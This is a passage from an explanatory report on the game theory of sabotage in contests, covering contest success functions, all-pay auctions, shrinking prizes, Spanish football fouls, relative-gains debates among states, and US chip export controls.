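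Decisiveness doesn't appear in the table because it changes the value of both activities equally. The figures apply to a small change from given outputs and don't predict which contestant will sabotage more, since both will adjust their effort and their costs may differ.

### Lopsided contests

In an even contest, a 1% change in either output changes the chance of winning by r/4 percentage points, so the effect keeps growing as the rule becomes more decisive. If one side is ahead, a very decisive rule shrinks the effect. With outputs of 60 and 30, a 1% change in either output changes the chance of winning by 0.22 points when r is 1, 0.32 when r is 2, 0.22 when r is 4 and 0.03 when r is 8. When r is 8, the leader already wins more than 99% of the time, so neither contestant has much reason to work harder or to sabotage.

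However, a large attack can pay even when a small one doesn't. On the same S-shaped curve, with a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 for each unit of output made or destroyed, a contestant who trails by 30 units has about a 5% chance of winning. Destroying one unit of the leader's output raises that chance by about 0.45 percentage points, an expected gain of 0.45 for a cost of 1. Destroying 50 units raises the chance to 88%, an expected gain of 83 for a cost of 50, provided the leader has that much to lose and does not respond. A contestant in this position does better to attack on a large scale or not at all. Once the lead reaches about 70 units, no attack pays.

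Evidence from sport gives some support to the idea that close contests attract more sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a study of Spanish football in which players were generally less likely to be sent off when the goal difference was larger. They also describe a study by Brown and Chowdhury of 9,646 British horse races in 2010, which counted it as sabotage when a jockey bumped or blocked another horse. Brown and Chowdhury found more interference in handicap races, where organizers make better horses carry more weight to even out the field. Both studies rely on offences that officials recorded, and officials may watch a close finish more carefully.

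### When the higher output always wins

If r grows without limit, or luck disappears, the contestant with the higher output wins, however small the lead. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. Two equal contestants can't settle on fixed amounts of effort, since either could win by exerting slightly more than the other. For a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, each chooses an effort at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Effort costs each of them 50 on average and each wins half the time, so neither has an expected net gain.

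Now suppose that, before the contest, contestant 1 doubles contestant 2's unit cost. Contestant 2 will never make more than 50 units of effort, because 50 units already cost as much as the prize is worth. Contestant 1 can win for certain by making 50 units, so its payoff rises from 0 to 50. Under the simple ratio rule, the same attack raised the attacker's payoff by only about 19. Contestant 2's average payoff is still zero, as it was before the attack.

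The victim responds by staying out of the contest half the time. *Asymmetric all-pay auctions* (2024) describes this as a probability mass at zero for the weaker player, a standard result for such contests since Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996). In the example, expected total effort falls from 100 units to 37.5. Under the ratio rule it falls from 50 to 33, so the attack discourages far more effort when luck plays no part in choosing the winner.

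*Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests*, by Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan, shows that a ratio rule with well-chosen decisiveness always draws more expected effort from two unequal contestants than the all-pay rule does. For the contestants above, the best r that keeps a pure-strategy equilibrium is about 1.4, which yields about 42 units of effort. At that r, doubling the rival's cost is worth about 29 to the attacker, so the organizer gets more effort than under the all-pay rule and also gives contestants less reason to sabotage each other.

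The all-pay rule also helps explain who sabotages in Amegashie and Runkel's four-player knockout. In an all-pay final with equal costs, the stronger finalist expects to gain the difference between the two players' values for the prize, and the weaker one expects nothing. A player who values winning at 100 expects to gain 40 against an opponent who values it at 60, and 60 against one who values it at 40. The strongest player has the most to gain from a weak opponent in the final. Amegashie and Runkel find that only the ablest player sabotages under one arrangement of the players, and nobody does under another. In the first arrangement, the ablest player may prefer a contest that allows sabotage.

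### Why saboteurs can win less often

In a knockout, sabotage can make a contestant less likely to win overall, even though it is the best response in each match (Klunover 2021, *When sabotage fails*, the published version of *Nice guys don't always finish last*). In Klunover's model, four players compete in two semi-finals and a final, and some are willing to sabotage while the others refuse. Under certain conditions the players who refuse are more likely to win the tournament, and in one example they win 53.4% of the time.

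The reason lies in the final, which works like the previous section's example of damage subtracted from output. In that example, a saboteur competing for a prize of 100 destroys 2 units of an honest opponent's output at a cost of 1. The opponent replaces them by exerting 27 units of effort instead of 25. Both end up with an output of 25 and an even chance of winning, so the saboteur has spent 1 without improving its odds.

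An honest finalist earns 25 against another honest player and 23 against a saboteur, while a saboteur would earn 24 and 22 against the same opponents. Reaching the final is therefore worth slightly more to an honest player. A saboteur can't remove this disadvantage by promising to behave, because once the final begins, sabotage raises their payoff for any given effort by the opponent. If each semi-final pairs an honest player with a saboteur, the honest one has more to gain, tries harder and wins more than half the time.

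The honest player's advantage is small, and it depends on the cost of sabotage rising quickly as the saboteur destroys more. If destroying all of an opponent's output cost little, the opponent could not replace it. Even though the honest player wins more often, the saboteur earns slightly more when the two meet in the final, 24 against 23, because replacing the lost output costs more than destroying it.

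## Fixed prizes and prizes that shrink when output is destroyed

In almost every example so far, the prize stayed the same size however much output the contestants destroyed. That fits a promotion, where the firm pays the winner the new salary even if the candidates have ruined each other's work, but not a war over farmland, where the winner gets only what the fighting has left.

### One winner or proportional shares

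An organizer can give a fixed prize to a single winner or divide it in proportion to output. Suppose two salespeople sell 60 and 40 units. They could compete for a single bonus of 100, with 60% and 40% chances of winning, or split a bonus pool of 100 into 60 and 40. The first salesperson expects 60 either way. If the first salesperson wrecks ten of the rival's sales, both the chance of winning the single bonus and the share of the pool rise to 60/90, or 67%.

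In both a winner-take-all contest and a fixed pool, a contestant's payoff is p × V − cost, where p is the probability of winning in the first and the share of the pool in the second. A contestant who cares only about the average payoff therefore has the same incentives to work and to sabotage in either contest (an equivalence derived in this report). The earlier results for winner-take-all contests also apply unchanged to a fixed pool.

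The equivalence requires the same formula to set the chances of winning a single prize and the shares of a divided pool. A small advantage matters far more in a sprint than in a proportional split, so the two create different incentives. The contestants also have to be indifferent to risk. Suppose someone values money by its square root, so that 100 is worth 10 and 50 is worth 7.07, and spends time rather than money on effort and sabotage. In an even contest, one more percentage point of chance or share is then worth 0.1 if the winner takes everything and about 0.07 if the contestants share the pool. The single prize gives this person about 40% more incentive both to work and to sabotage.

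### When the prize depends on output

Now let the prize depend on total output, Y, according to

prize = 100 × (Y/100)^g

If g is 0, the prize is always 100. If g is 1, the prize is proportional to output, and if g is 1.5, a 1% fall in output cuts the prize by about 1.5%. Suppose two contestants each produce 50 units and share the prize in proportion to their outputs, so each starts with 50. The table, calculated for this report, shows what happens if one destroys 10 units of the other's output, before subtracting the cost of the attack. The last column shows what the attacker would have received by producing 10 more units instead.

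| g | Prize after the attack | Saboteur receives | Victim receives | Saboteur would receive after making 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55.6 | 44.4 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 94.9 | 52.7 | 42.2 | 57.2 |
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 85.4 | 47.4 | 37.9 | 62.9 |

With a fixed prize, the saboteur gains 5.6 from the attack. When g is 1, the saboteur gets a larger share of a smaller prize, and the two effects cancel exactly. When g is 1.5, the saboteur loses money even if the attack is free. The victim loses more, however, so a saboteur who cares about the gap between them may still attack.

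Contestant 1's share of the prize can be rearranged as

y1 × (100/Y)^(1 − g)

so the second factor is the value of each unit of contestant 1's own output. Destroying the rival's output lowers Y, which raises that value only if g is below 1. Under proportional sharing, this holds however large or small contestant 1 is.

The formula can describe a market. If two growers sell the same crop and buyers pay less per unit when there is more of it, g is below 1, and ruining part of the rival's harvest raises the price of one's own. If the growers sell into a world market so large that their harvests don't affect the price, g is 1, and ruining a rival's field doesn't help the other grower. A value of g above 1 could describe two shops whose combined stock draws customers whom neither could attract alone.

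The value of g also affects how cheap sabotage must be to pay better than production. With outputs of 50 each, making one more unit adds (1 + g)/2 to a contestant's payoff, and destroying one of the rival's adds (1 − g)/2. Sabotage is therefore the better use of money only if destroying a unit costs less than (1 − g)/(1 + g) times as much as making one. That fraction is 1 for a fixed prize, 1/3 when g is 0.5 and 1/19 when g is 0.9. Even a prize that shrinks only partly with output can therefore rule out most sabotage, unless destruction is very cheap.

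The larger contestant gains more from each unit destroyed, because the higher value applies to more of its own output. When g is 0.5 and total output is 100, a contestant that produces 80 units gains about 0.4 from destroying one unit of its rival's output, while a contestant that produces 20 gains about 0.1.

The limit of 1 applies to the simple ratio rule. If the rule has decisiveness r and the contestants are even, cutting the rival's output by 1 per cent raises the saboteur's expected share by about r/2 per cent and lowers the prize by about g/2 per cent, so sabotage can pay when r is greater than g. For example, with r = 3 and g = 1.5, destroying 10 of the rival's 50 units lowers the prize to 85 but raises the saboteur's expected payoff from 50 to about 56.

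### Sharing what a group has produced

Partners in a firm or members of a cooperative divide what they produce together, so their prize shrinks when one of them sabotages another's work. Beviá and Corchón (2006), in *Rational Sabotage in Cooperative Production with Heterogeneous Agents*, derive the necessary and sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in which nobody sabotages. Whether such an equilibrium exists depends on the production technology, the members' relative productivity, and how closely each member's reward follows their contribution (the "degree of meritocracy"). All else equal, meritocratic sharing gives members more reason to sabotage than egalitarian sharing does. In a working paper, *Rational sabotage in cooperative production*, the same economists add the number of members and the degree of congestion to these factors.

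The formula above gives a simple version of this result, again worked here. Let the members divide a fraction m of the prize in proportion to output and the rest equally, so that m = 0 is complete equality and m = 1 is the proportional rule. For members with equal outputs, the first unit of sabotage raises the saboteur's payoff only if

m > g

Under complete equality, a saboteur gets the same fraction of a smaller prize, so always loses. In the example with g = 0.5, destroying 10 units lowers the saboteur's payoff from 50 to 49.0 when m is 0.3 and raises it to 51.1 when m is 0.7. The threshold is the same for any number of equal members, but the gain is smaller in a larger group. When total output is 100, destroying one unit adds (m − g)/2 to the saboteur's payoff in a pair and (m − g)/10 in a group of ten.

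Equal sharing prevents sabotage but also discourages work, because part of the value of each member's output goes to the others. *Equal, proportional, and mixed sharing of cooperative production* examines a family of sharing rules between the two extremes, in which one parameter affects both how much people work and how much they sabotage. In its worked example, two equal members produce a total output of 100, and one more unit adds (g + m)/2 to its maker's payoff and g to the prize. If m equals g, each member receives the full value of their additional work, and neither gains by destroying the other's output. This balance is hard to strike because the group would have to know g, and members with unequal outputs would have different thresholds.

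### Prizes that contestants help to set

Even when no one can damage a rival's output, a prize that depends on performance changes how contestants behave. Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak (2018), in *Asymmetric endogenous prize contests*, model two contestants, one of whom starts with an advantage. The weaker one spends more in equilibrium but remains less likely to win. When effort increases the value of the prize, the weaker contestant competes more aggressively and wins more often than it would for a fixed prize. They also analyze what they call destructive contests, in which effort reduces the value of the prize, as when two armies fight over a city. Neither contestant attacks the other's output in these contests, so the results concern how evenly matched a contest is, not how much a contestant would spend on sabotage.

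In Adrian Chung's *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage*, contestants choose their own prizes, much as a salesperson might accept a harder quota in return for a larger bonus. They do not sabotage each other in any subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which each contestant's plan remains their best choice at every later stage. In the g example, sabotage stops because it destroys part of the saboteur's own reward, whereas Chung's contestants fix their rewards before any sabotage can occur.

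### What a larger fixed prize buys

Whether raising a fixed prize produces more work or more sabotage depends on the model. The table extends the first section's example of Amegashie's two-stage model, in which a unit of sabotage costs 1 and adds 1 to the rival's unit cost of effort. All figures are per contestant.

| Prize | Units of sabotage | Unit cost of effort | Units of effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
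| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 24 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

The value to a contestant of one more unit of sabotage equals the number of units of effort the rival will make, so contestants keep attacking until the rival's effort falls to one unit. A larger prize might have drawn out more effort, but that effort would make the contestant a better target. Amegashie notes in an overview that this happens even though the contestants are identical.

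Above a prize of 4, each contestant's payoff also stays at 1. Raising the prize from 20 to 100 costs the organizer 80 more and produces no more effort. The contestants are no better off, because they spend the whole increase on sabotaging each other and on effort that has become more expensive. If the cost of a unit of sabotage rose to 5, contestants would not sabotage until the prize passed 20, and effort would level off at five units.

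In Lazear's model, effort and sabotage both keep rising with the prize, and sabotage displaces only some of the effort. Lazear used his result to explain why a firm might deliberately narrow the pay gap between workers it promotes and workers it passes over. A smaller gap reduces both sabotage and effort, so output rises only if there was a lot of sabotage to begin with. In the earlier example where output responded more strongly to sabotage than to effort, cutting the prize from 400 to 100 doubled output.

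In a 2003 model of promotions by K.-P. Chen, a larger prize raises effort and leaves sabotage unchanged. Amegashie attributes this to an assumption that part of the model is linear, and says the result doesn't hold generally. In the earlier example, sabotage stayed at 2 units when the prize doubled for a similar reason, since each unit of effort was as hard as the last. If effort became harder as contestants did more of it, a larger prize would make the first few, easier acts of sabotage more attractive.

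These models predict different effects from a larger prize because they rest on different assumptions about costs and damage, so an employer can't know what to expect from theory alone. In most laboratory experiments, sabotage rises with the gap between winners' and losers' prizes. A rule change in football provides evidence from professionals with a lot at stake.

### Three points for a win

Until 1995, a team in the Spanish football league earned two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a defeat. From the 1995/96 season, the league awarded three points for a win to encourage attacking play. The points for a draw or a defeat stayed the same.

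If its opponent equalized, a leading team lost one point under the old rule and two under the new one. A trailing team still gained one point by equalizing, though it had more to gain if it then won. We would therefore expect the new rule to increase the incentive to obstruct opponents most for teams that are ahead.

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared the same teams' behavior in the league and in another competition that had kept its old incentives. The rule could not explain changes common to both competitions, so they attributed only the difference between the two changes to the new points. After the rule change, teams attacked more but also committed substantially more sabotage, and the number of goals did not change. Palacios-Huerta (2019), in *Tras la senda de Galileo*, a review of economic research on sport, lists shots at goal and corner kicks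 among the measures of attack that rose, and fouls and yellow cards among the measures of sabotage. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored fewer goals and allowed their opponents fewer attempts.

Because both attack and sabotage rose, the results fit Lazear's model better than Amegashie's plateau or Chen's constant sabotage. They can't rule out a plateau at higher stakes, since the study covered only two values for a win. The unchanged number of goals also doesn't show that teams put as much effort into sabotage as into attack, because goals reflect the effects of the two activities, not the effort each took.

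del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, studied red cards, which remove a player for the rest of the match and so cost a team much more than a yellow card. They used referees' reports from the last season under the old rule and the first under the new one. The table gives the average number of sending-offs per match, according to whether the offender's team was losing, drawing or winning at the time.

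| Offender's team was | 1994/95 | 1995/96 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Drawing | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Sending-offs nearly doubled among winning teams and fell among losing teams. These averages don't account for how long teams spent ahead or behind, so del Corral and colleagues also estimated each team's probability of a sending-off in each minute, using 151,200 observations and controlling for the teams, the referee, local rivalries, the stage of the match and earlier red cards. Under the old rule, a winning team was 0.05 percentage points less likely than a drawing team to have a player sent off in a given minute. Under the new rule, it was 0.04 points more likely. A losing team was 0.11 points more likely than a drawing team to have a player sent off under the old rule, and 0.08 points more likely under the new one. These differences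 are sizeable relative to the overall rate, since the seasonal averages imply that a team had a player sent off in only about 0.23% of minutes.

The points would lead us to expect the increase among winning teams. However, with these controls but no separate effects for winning and losing teams, del Corral and colleagues found no significant change between the seasons in the likelihood of a sending-off. The larger prize seems to have moved serious fouls from losing teams to winning ones without clearly increasing the total. Red cards also record only fouls that referees saw and punished, and a team defending a lead makes more tackles, some of which will go wrong without any intention to obstruct.

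Del Corral and colleagues had no other competition for comparison, so anything else that changed between the two seasons could affect their result. They argue that consecutive seasons involve mostly the same players and that teams adapt quickly to a new rule. They also criticize Garicano and Palacios-Huerta for using the 1998/99 season, when FIFA had just made some tackles from behind punishable by a red card. This criticism is weaker if the competition that Garicano and Palacios-Huerta used for comparison also adopted the tackling rule, because the comparison would then remove most of the rule's effect.

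Sabotage also reduced the money available from football. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that attendance suffered after the rule change, and that teams that sabotaged more lowered attendance at their rivals' home stadiums. In the g example, a saboteur shared in the loss when the prize shrank. But if the rival loses the ticket sales, the prize can shrink without giving the saboteur any reason to stop. A league could pool its ticket revenue so that each team bears part of the damage it causes.

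### More than one prize

Dividing a fixed prize among several places can change whom contestants sabotage. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, model three contestants of different abilities whose output also depends on luck. A contestant gains most by sabotaging the stronger of its two opponents when only first place earns a prize. Under the paper's assumptions about luck, it gains most by sabotaging the weaker one when first and second place earn the same and only last place loses.

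To win, a contestant must finish ahead of both opponents, and the stronger one is more likely to prevent that. To avoid last place, the contestant must finish ahead of only one, and the weaker one is easier to beat. An example worked out for this report extends the S-shaped curve from the previous section to three contestants with outputs of 60, 50 and 40. The middle contestant can destroy 10 units of either opponent's output.

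| Middle contestant's chance of | No sabotage | After attacking the stronger | After attacking the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing first | 24% | 42% | 26% |
| Finishing first or second | 76% | 81% | 89% |

This difference matters to a firm that wants to promote its best employee. Huang and colleagues find that a winner-take-all prize often leads to an equilibrium in which sabotage evens out the contestants' chances of promotion, so the firm learns little from the result about who is best. Offering several prizes can lead contestants to sabotage the weaker ones, which leaves the strongest more likely to come first.

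This depends on the size of the gaps between the prizes and on how luck is distributed, and it doesn't remove sabotage. Huang and colleagues assume that the first small amount of sabotage costs almost nothing, so every contestant sabotages at least one opponent whatever the prizes are. An organizer who spreads the prizes may therefore identify the best contestant more reliably while the weakest loses more of its work to sabotage.

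## When states care about relative gains

The contestants in the models so far care only about their own payoffs, so they sabotage only as long as it raises those payoffs. States may also care about how their rivals do. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1980s about whether governments judge an outcome by what their own country gains (absolute gains) or by how that gain compares with a rival's (relative gains). A government that counts a rival's loss as a benefit may spend resources on sabotage that brings it no other benefit.

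### Why a partner's larger gain might matter

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist, started from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or protect them from attack. He argued that under anarchy an insecure state has to ask who will gain more from a deal, not only whether both sides will gain. If the gains are split two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other.

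Robert Keohane and other neoliberal institutionalists accepted that states live under anarchy but thought they could still cooperate for mutual benefit, especially when international institutions make their promises more credible. Joseph Grieco attacked this view in 1988. In his central claims, quoted in *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992), he called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that their main aim in any relationship is to keep others from improving their relative capabilities. A state may therefore leave an arrangement that brings it large absolute gains if its partner is gaining more.

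Grieco also put the idea into a formula:

U = x − k(w − x)

Here x is the state's own gain, w is the other state's gain, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. Grieco held that k is always above 0, even between allies.

Lieshout tests the formula on a deal that gives one state 25 and its partner 60. When k is 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts, although Grieco's verbal claim implies that it should refuse because its partner gains more. Lieshout considers this a defect, but it is one only if we read the verbal claim as a strict rule, since the weight k allows for mild as well as strong concern. When k is 1, the utility is −10 and the state refuses.

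### What a rival's loss is worth

The formula can be rearranged as

U = (1 + k)x − kw

A unit of the state's own gain is worth 1 + k to it, and a unit of its rival's gain costs it k. Now suppose the state can pay c to destroy L of the rival's gain. Its utility changes by kL − (1 + k)c, so the attack is worthwhile only if

L/c > (1 + k)/k

Under this condition, which was worked out for this report, each unit spent has to destroy more than 5 units of the rival's gain when k is 0.25, more than 2 when k is 1, and more than 1.1 when k is 10. The minimum ratio approaches 1 as k grows but never goes below it, because an attack that takes more from the attacker than from the victim widens the gap.

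The same ratio decides whether the state accepts a deal. It refuses when w/x is greater than (1 + k)/k, so a state that turns down 25 because its partner would get 60 would also give up 25 to destroy 60 of that partner's gains. Yet few governments that walk away from trade talks go on to attack the other side's factories. Lieshout's main objection to Grieco helps explain why. He argues that a state compares any action with the status quo and will refuse an arrangement that leaves it worse off, even if its partner does worse still, but may accept an alliance that benefits its ally far more if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. The formula can account for the alliance if x and w are measured from what would have happened otherwise. But it still implies that a state with k above 1/3 would give up 5 to make its rival lose 20. If that is implausible, either the formula or such a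 high value of k is doubtful.

A concern for relative gains also makes it harder for rivals to agree to leave each other alone. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for politics students, uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain the debate over relative gains. If we apply its payoffs to sabotage, each state gets −1 if both hold back and −5 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 0 and the other gets −10. In a single round, each state does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In repeated rounds, each state's fear that the other will stop holding back can keep both from attacking.

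Suppose each state would respond to a single attack by attacking in every later round. If neither cares about the gap, restraint holds if the chance of another round is at least 20%. That minimum rises to 47% when k is 0.25 and to 73% when k is 1 (calculated for this report), because the attacker now also values the lead of 10 it gains from a one-sided attack. The essay adds that repetition offers no protection when one side can eliminate the other, because there would be no later round.

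### Where the concern comes from

Grieco's formula assumes a concern for relative gains without deriving it. Robert Powell derived it in a 1991 article. The states in his model care only about absolute gains, but one of them may later use force, and a state that has gained more would then be stronger. When fighting would bring such heavy losses that force is not a realistic option, states can accept unequal gains. When the losses would be small, they act as though relative gains mattered, and cooperation breaks down, even though their preferences are the same. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares this with economics, where a firm maximizes profit whether it has competitors or a monopoly.

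In later work on bargaining, Powell (1996) relates the probability of war to the disparity between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power, so a shift in power can create a danger of war. Suppose two states each hold half of a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. With an even chance of winning, a state expects 40 from war and keeps 50 by staying at peace. If it grows until it would win 65% of the time, it expects 55 from war, which is more than it keeps at peace, so its neighbour has good reason to worry about that growth.

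A small model worked for this report turns this argument into a value for k. Two states each have wealth R, and there is a probability d that they will fight over a prize V. Each state's chance of winning is its share of their combined wealth, and fighting does not use that wealth up. One more unit of wealth is then worth 1 to a state directly, plus dV/(4R) through better odds. One more unit for the rival costs it dV/(4R). For small gains, these are the weights in Grieco's formula, with

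k = dV / (4R)

If R is 100 and V is 400, k is 0.25 when the chance of a fight is one in four and 1 when a fight is certain. If a fight is impossible, k is 0, and unlike a spiteful state, this one has no reason to spend resources on causing a rival's loss.

Relative strength can matter without a war. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models states whose arms also influence how they settle other disputes. They can cooperate by limiting military spending, but each must still spend enough to deter an attack. The cost of arming also makes peace less valuable to each state, so attacking becomes relatively more attractive and the other state has more reason to arm. In this model, k would therefore stay above zero even for two states that never fight.

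### More than two states

Duncan Snidal argued, also in 1991, that a concern for relative gains seriously obstructs cooperation when there are only two states, but much less when there are more. A simplified case, in which each state compares its own gain with the average gain of the others, shows why. Two states that care only about the gap between them get nothing from a deal that benefits both equally. If a third state is outside the deal, both gain relative to it.

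The same change makes sabotage less attractive. With n states, destroying L of one rival's gain lowers the others' average by only L/(n − 1), so the condition becomes

L/c > (n − 1)(1 + k)/k

When k is 1, the minimum ratio is 2 with two states, 4 with three and 18 with ten. Konrad's point that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon therefore also holds for states that care about relative gains.

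The result depends on giving every other state the same weight. A government that measures itself almost entirely against one rival is effectively in the two-state case, however many other countries exist. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell and Snidal defended their models, and Snidal added a further proof.

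The two camps were closer than this exchange suggests. According to *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996), both accepted that the concern for relative gains varies with circumstances, so the disagreement is mostly about how large k is in a given case. That is hard to settle because nobody can observe k directly. We can infer it from a government's choices only if we also know what the government expected each side to gain.

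### When the damage spreads to the attacker

States that compete often trade with each other, and their scientists use each other's results. Suppose the attacker loses a share q of whatever it destroys. Its own loss is then c + qL, and the attack is worthwhile only if

k/(1 + k) > q + c/L

The table, calculated for this report, gives the smallest ratio of damage to cost, L/c, that the attack has to exceed.

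| Weight on the gap (k) | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 10 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | Never worthwhile |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Very large | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |

Where the table has "never worthwhile", the share q is too high for even a free attack to leave the attacker better off by its own standard. In the previous section's example of a prize that shrank faster than output, the saboteur lost about 2.6 from a free attack and the victim lost about 12.1. That makes q about 0.21, so the attack would have been worthwhile for a saboteur with k above 0.27.

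### Fixed prizes and mixed rivalry

When two parties compete for a fixed prize, one side's gain in expected winnings is the other's loss. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner made a similar point about international bargaining, that when two states divide something, a better share for one is a worse share for the other. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* illustrates this with the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border. The agreement confirmed the existing line, so India accepted less than it claimed, and any goodwill that followed did not change the division.

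A contestant for a fixed prize behaves like a state with a very large k, even if it cares only about its own payoff. Sabotage that costs c and moves L of expected winnings from the rival to the saboteur is profitable whenever L/c is above 1. In the spillover condition, this is the case where k is 0 and q is −1, because the attacker gains one unit for every unit the rival loses.

Most technological rivalry lies between a fixed prize and a shared benefit. Suppose a rival's new technology is worth 100 to it, and 30 of that comes from customers and influence taken from another country. The remaining 70 is new value, and the other country gains a further 10% of that amount, or 7, through cheaper goods and published research. If that country destroyed the technology, it would recover 30 and lose 7, a gain of 23 before the cost of the attack. If only 5 of the 100 came at its expense, it would recover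 5 and lose 9.5. A government with no concern for relative gains would attack in the first case if the attack cost less than 23, and would not attack in the second even if the attack cost nothing.

Estimates of how much of AI's value is contested and how much is shared differ widely. People who expect the first country with very advanced AI to gain a lasting advantage over all others think nearly all of the value is contested, while those who expect AI to spread as electricity did think most of it is shared.

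### Refusing to sell chips

Open University teaching material on international relations gives the United States and China as an example of countries that might sacrifice economic growth if they focused on relative gains. American controls on chip exports are a case of this trade-off. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. The next month the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips.

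The United States gave up sales by its own firms to deny China a larger gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sales would bring the United States 10 and China 25. Refusing to sell is worthwhile if 25/10 exceeds (1 + k)/k, which means k must be above 0.67. But if Chinese buyers can recover 15 of their 25 by using other chips, each side loses 10, and no value of k justifies refusing.

The policy loosened in late 2025. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing export applications for chips of that class case by case instead of presuming refusal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that the controls pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips. If he was right, a refusal destroys less of China's gain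 than it seems to. The 25% charge also changes the calculation. If it raised the price and moved 5 from the buyers to the United States, the gains would be 15 for the United States and 20 for China, and the United States would refuse only if k were above 3. The government may therefore have loosened the policy because it worried less about China's gains, or because it worried just as much but had changed its estimates of what each side would gain.

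The formula treats refusing to sell and sabotage alike, though they are different acts. An exporting state that refuses a licence openly withholds its own country's goods under its own law, and the buyer keeps what it already has and can look for another supplier. A saboteur damages the rival's property, usually in secret and in breach of the rival's law. A refusal can harm the rival by no more than the trade was worth to it, while sabotage can also destroy what the rival built on its own. An exporter also gives up more revenue as it refuses more sales, whereas a saboteur's costs need not rise with the value of what it destroys.

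## Why strong contestants are attacked and how they respond

With three or more contestants, a saboteur must choose whom to attack, and most models predict that they will pick the strongest rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the idea to a 1954 paper by Shubik on the truel, a duel between three people.

Suppose the three shooters hit their targets 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. They all fire at once, and each aims at the better shot of the other two. The two best shooters aim at each other and the worst aims at the best, so nobody aims at the worst. If the survivors keep firing by the same rule until no more than one is left, the worst shot survives 83% of the time and each of the others about 4% (calculated for this report).

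### Choosing a target

When only first place earns a prize, the stronger of two opponents is the better target, as the earlier example with outputs of 60, 50 and 40 showed. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, proves that in any such contest with at least three contestants, destroying a unit of a strong rival's output raises a contestant's chance of winning more than destroying a unit of a weak rival's. The proof requires luck to meet a condition that most commonly used distributions satisfy.

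In the example, the three contestants' chances of winning are 67%, 24% and 9%. For the middle contestant, destroying one unit of the strongest rival's output adds about 1.63 percentage points, and destroying one unit of the weakest rival's adds only 0.22. Making one more unit of its own output adds 1.85, the sum of the two, because the contestant gains on both rivals. Attacking the strongest rival is therefore better than working if destroying a unit costs less than 88% as much as making one.

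Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also finds that more able members of an organization suffer more attacks and that the most able may not have the best chance of promotion. Amegashie and Runkel quote Chen's example of Mario Cuomo, a former governor of New York whom many people long regarded as a leading contender for the presidency. Chen thought Cuomo faded as a contender because too many people saw him as a potential rival.

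Chen's contestants differ in how well they sabotage as well as in how well they work. As Münster explains, the contestant who suffers most in Chen's model is the one with the greatest ability to work relative to its ability to sabotage. An employee who excels at both may therefore be sabotaged less than a colleague who is good at the job but bad at sabotage. In Münster's own model, only the ability to work matters. The models differ because Münster adds up the damage from each attacker separately, whereas in Chen's model an attack does less damage if others have already attacked the same person.

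### How attacks even out the chances

Münster's strongest result comes from a simple version of the model, in which a contestant's output is its effort, minus the sabotage it receives, plus luck. The cost of sabotage depends only on the total amount, not on how the saboteur divides it among its rivals.

Suppose contestant A is more likely to win than contestant B, and contestant C is attacking both. C can move a unit of sabotage from B to A at no extra cost, and this raises C's chance of winning. C therefore keeps shifting sabotage to A until A and B are equally likely to win. If every contestant attacks every other, the same argument applies to each pair, so all n contestants win with probability 1/n, even if some are much more able than others.

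The table, calculated for this report, gives an example with three contestants and a prize of 450. Luck follows the same S-shaped curve as before. For the two more able contestants, x units of effort cost x²/2 and s units of sabotage cost s²/2. Both cost the third contestant twice as much.

| | Each abler contestant | Less able contestant |
|---|---|---|
| **Sabotage impossible** | | |
| Effort | 10.8 | 3.5 |
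| Chance of winning | 40% | 19% |
| Payoff | 123 | 75 |
| **Sabotage possible** | | |
| Effort | 10 | 5 |
| Sabotage received | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Output | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Chance of winning | 33% | 33% |
| Payoff | 87.5 | 119 |

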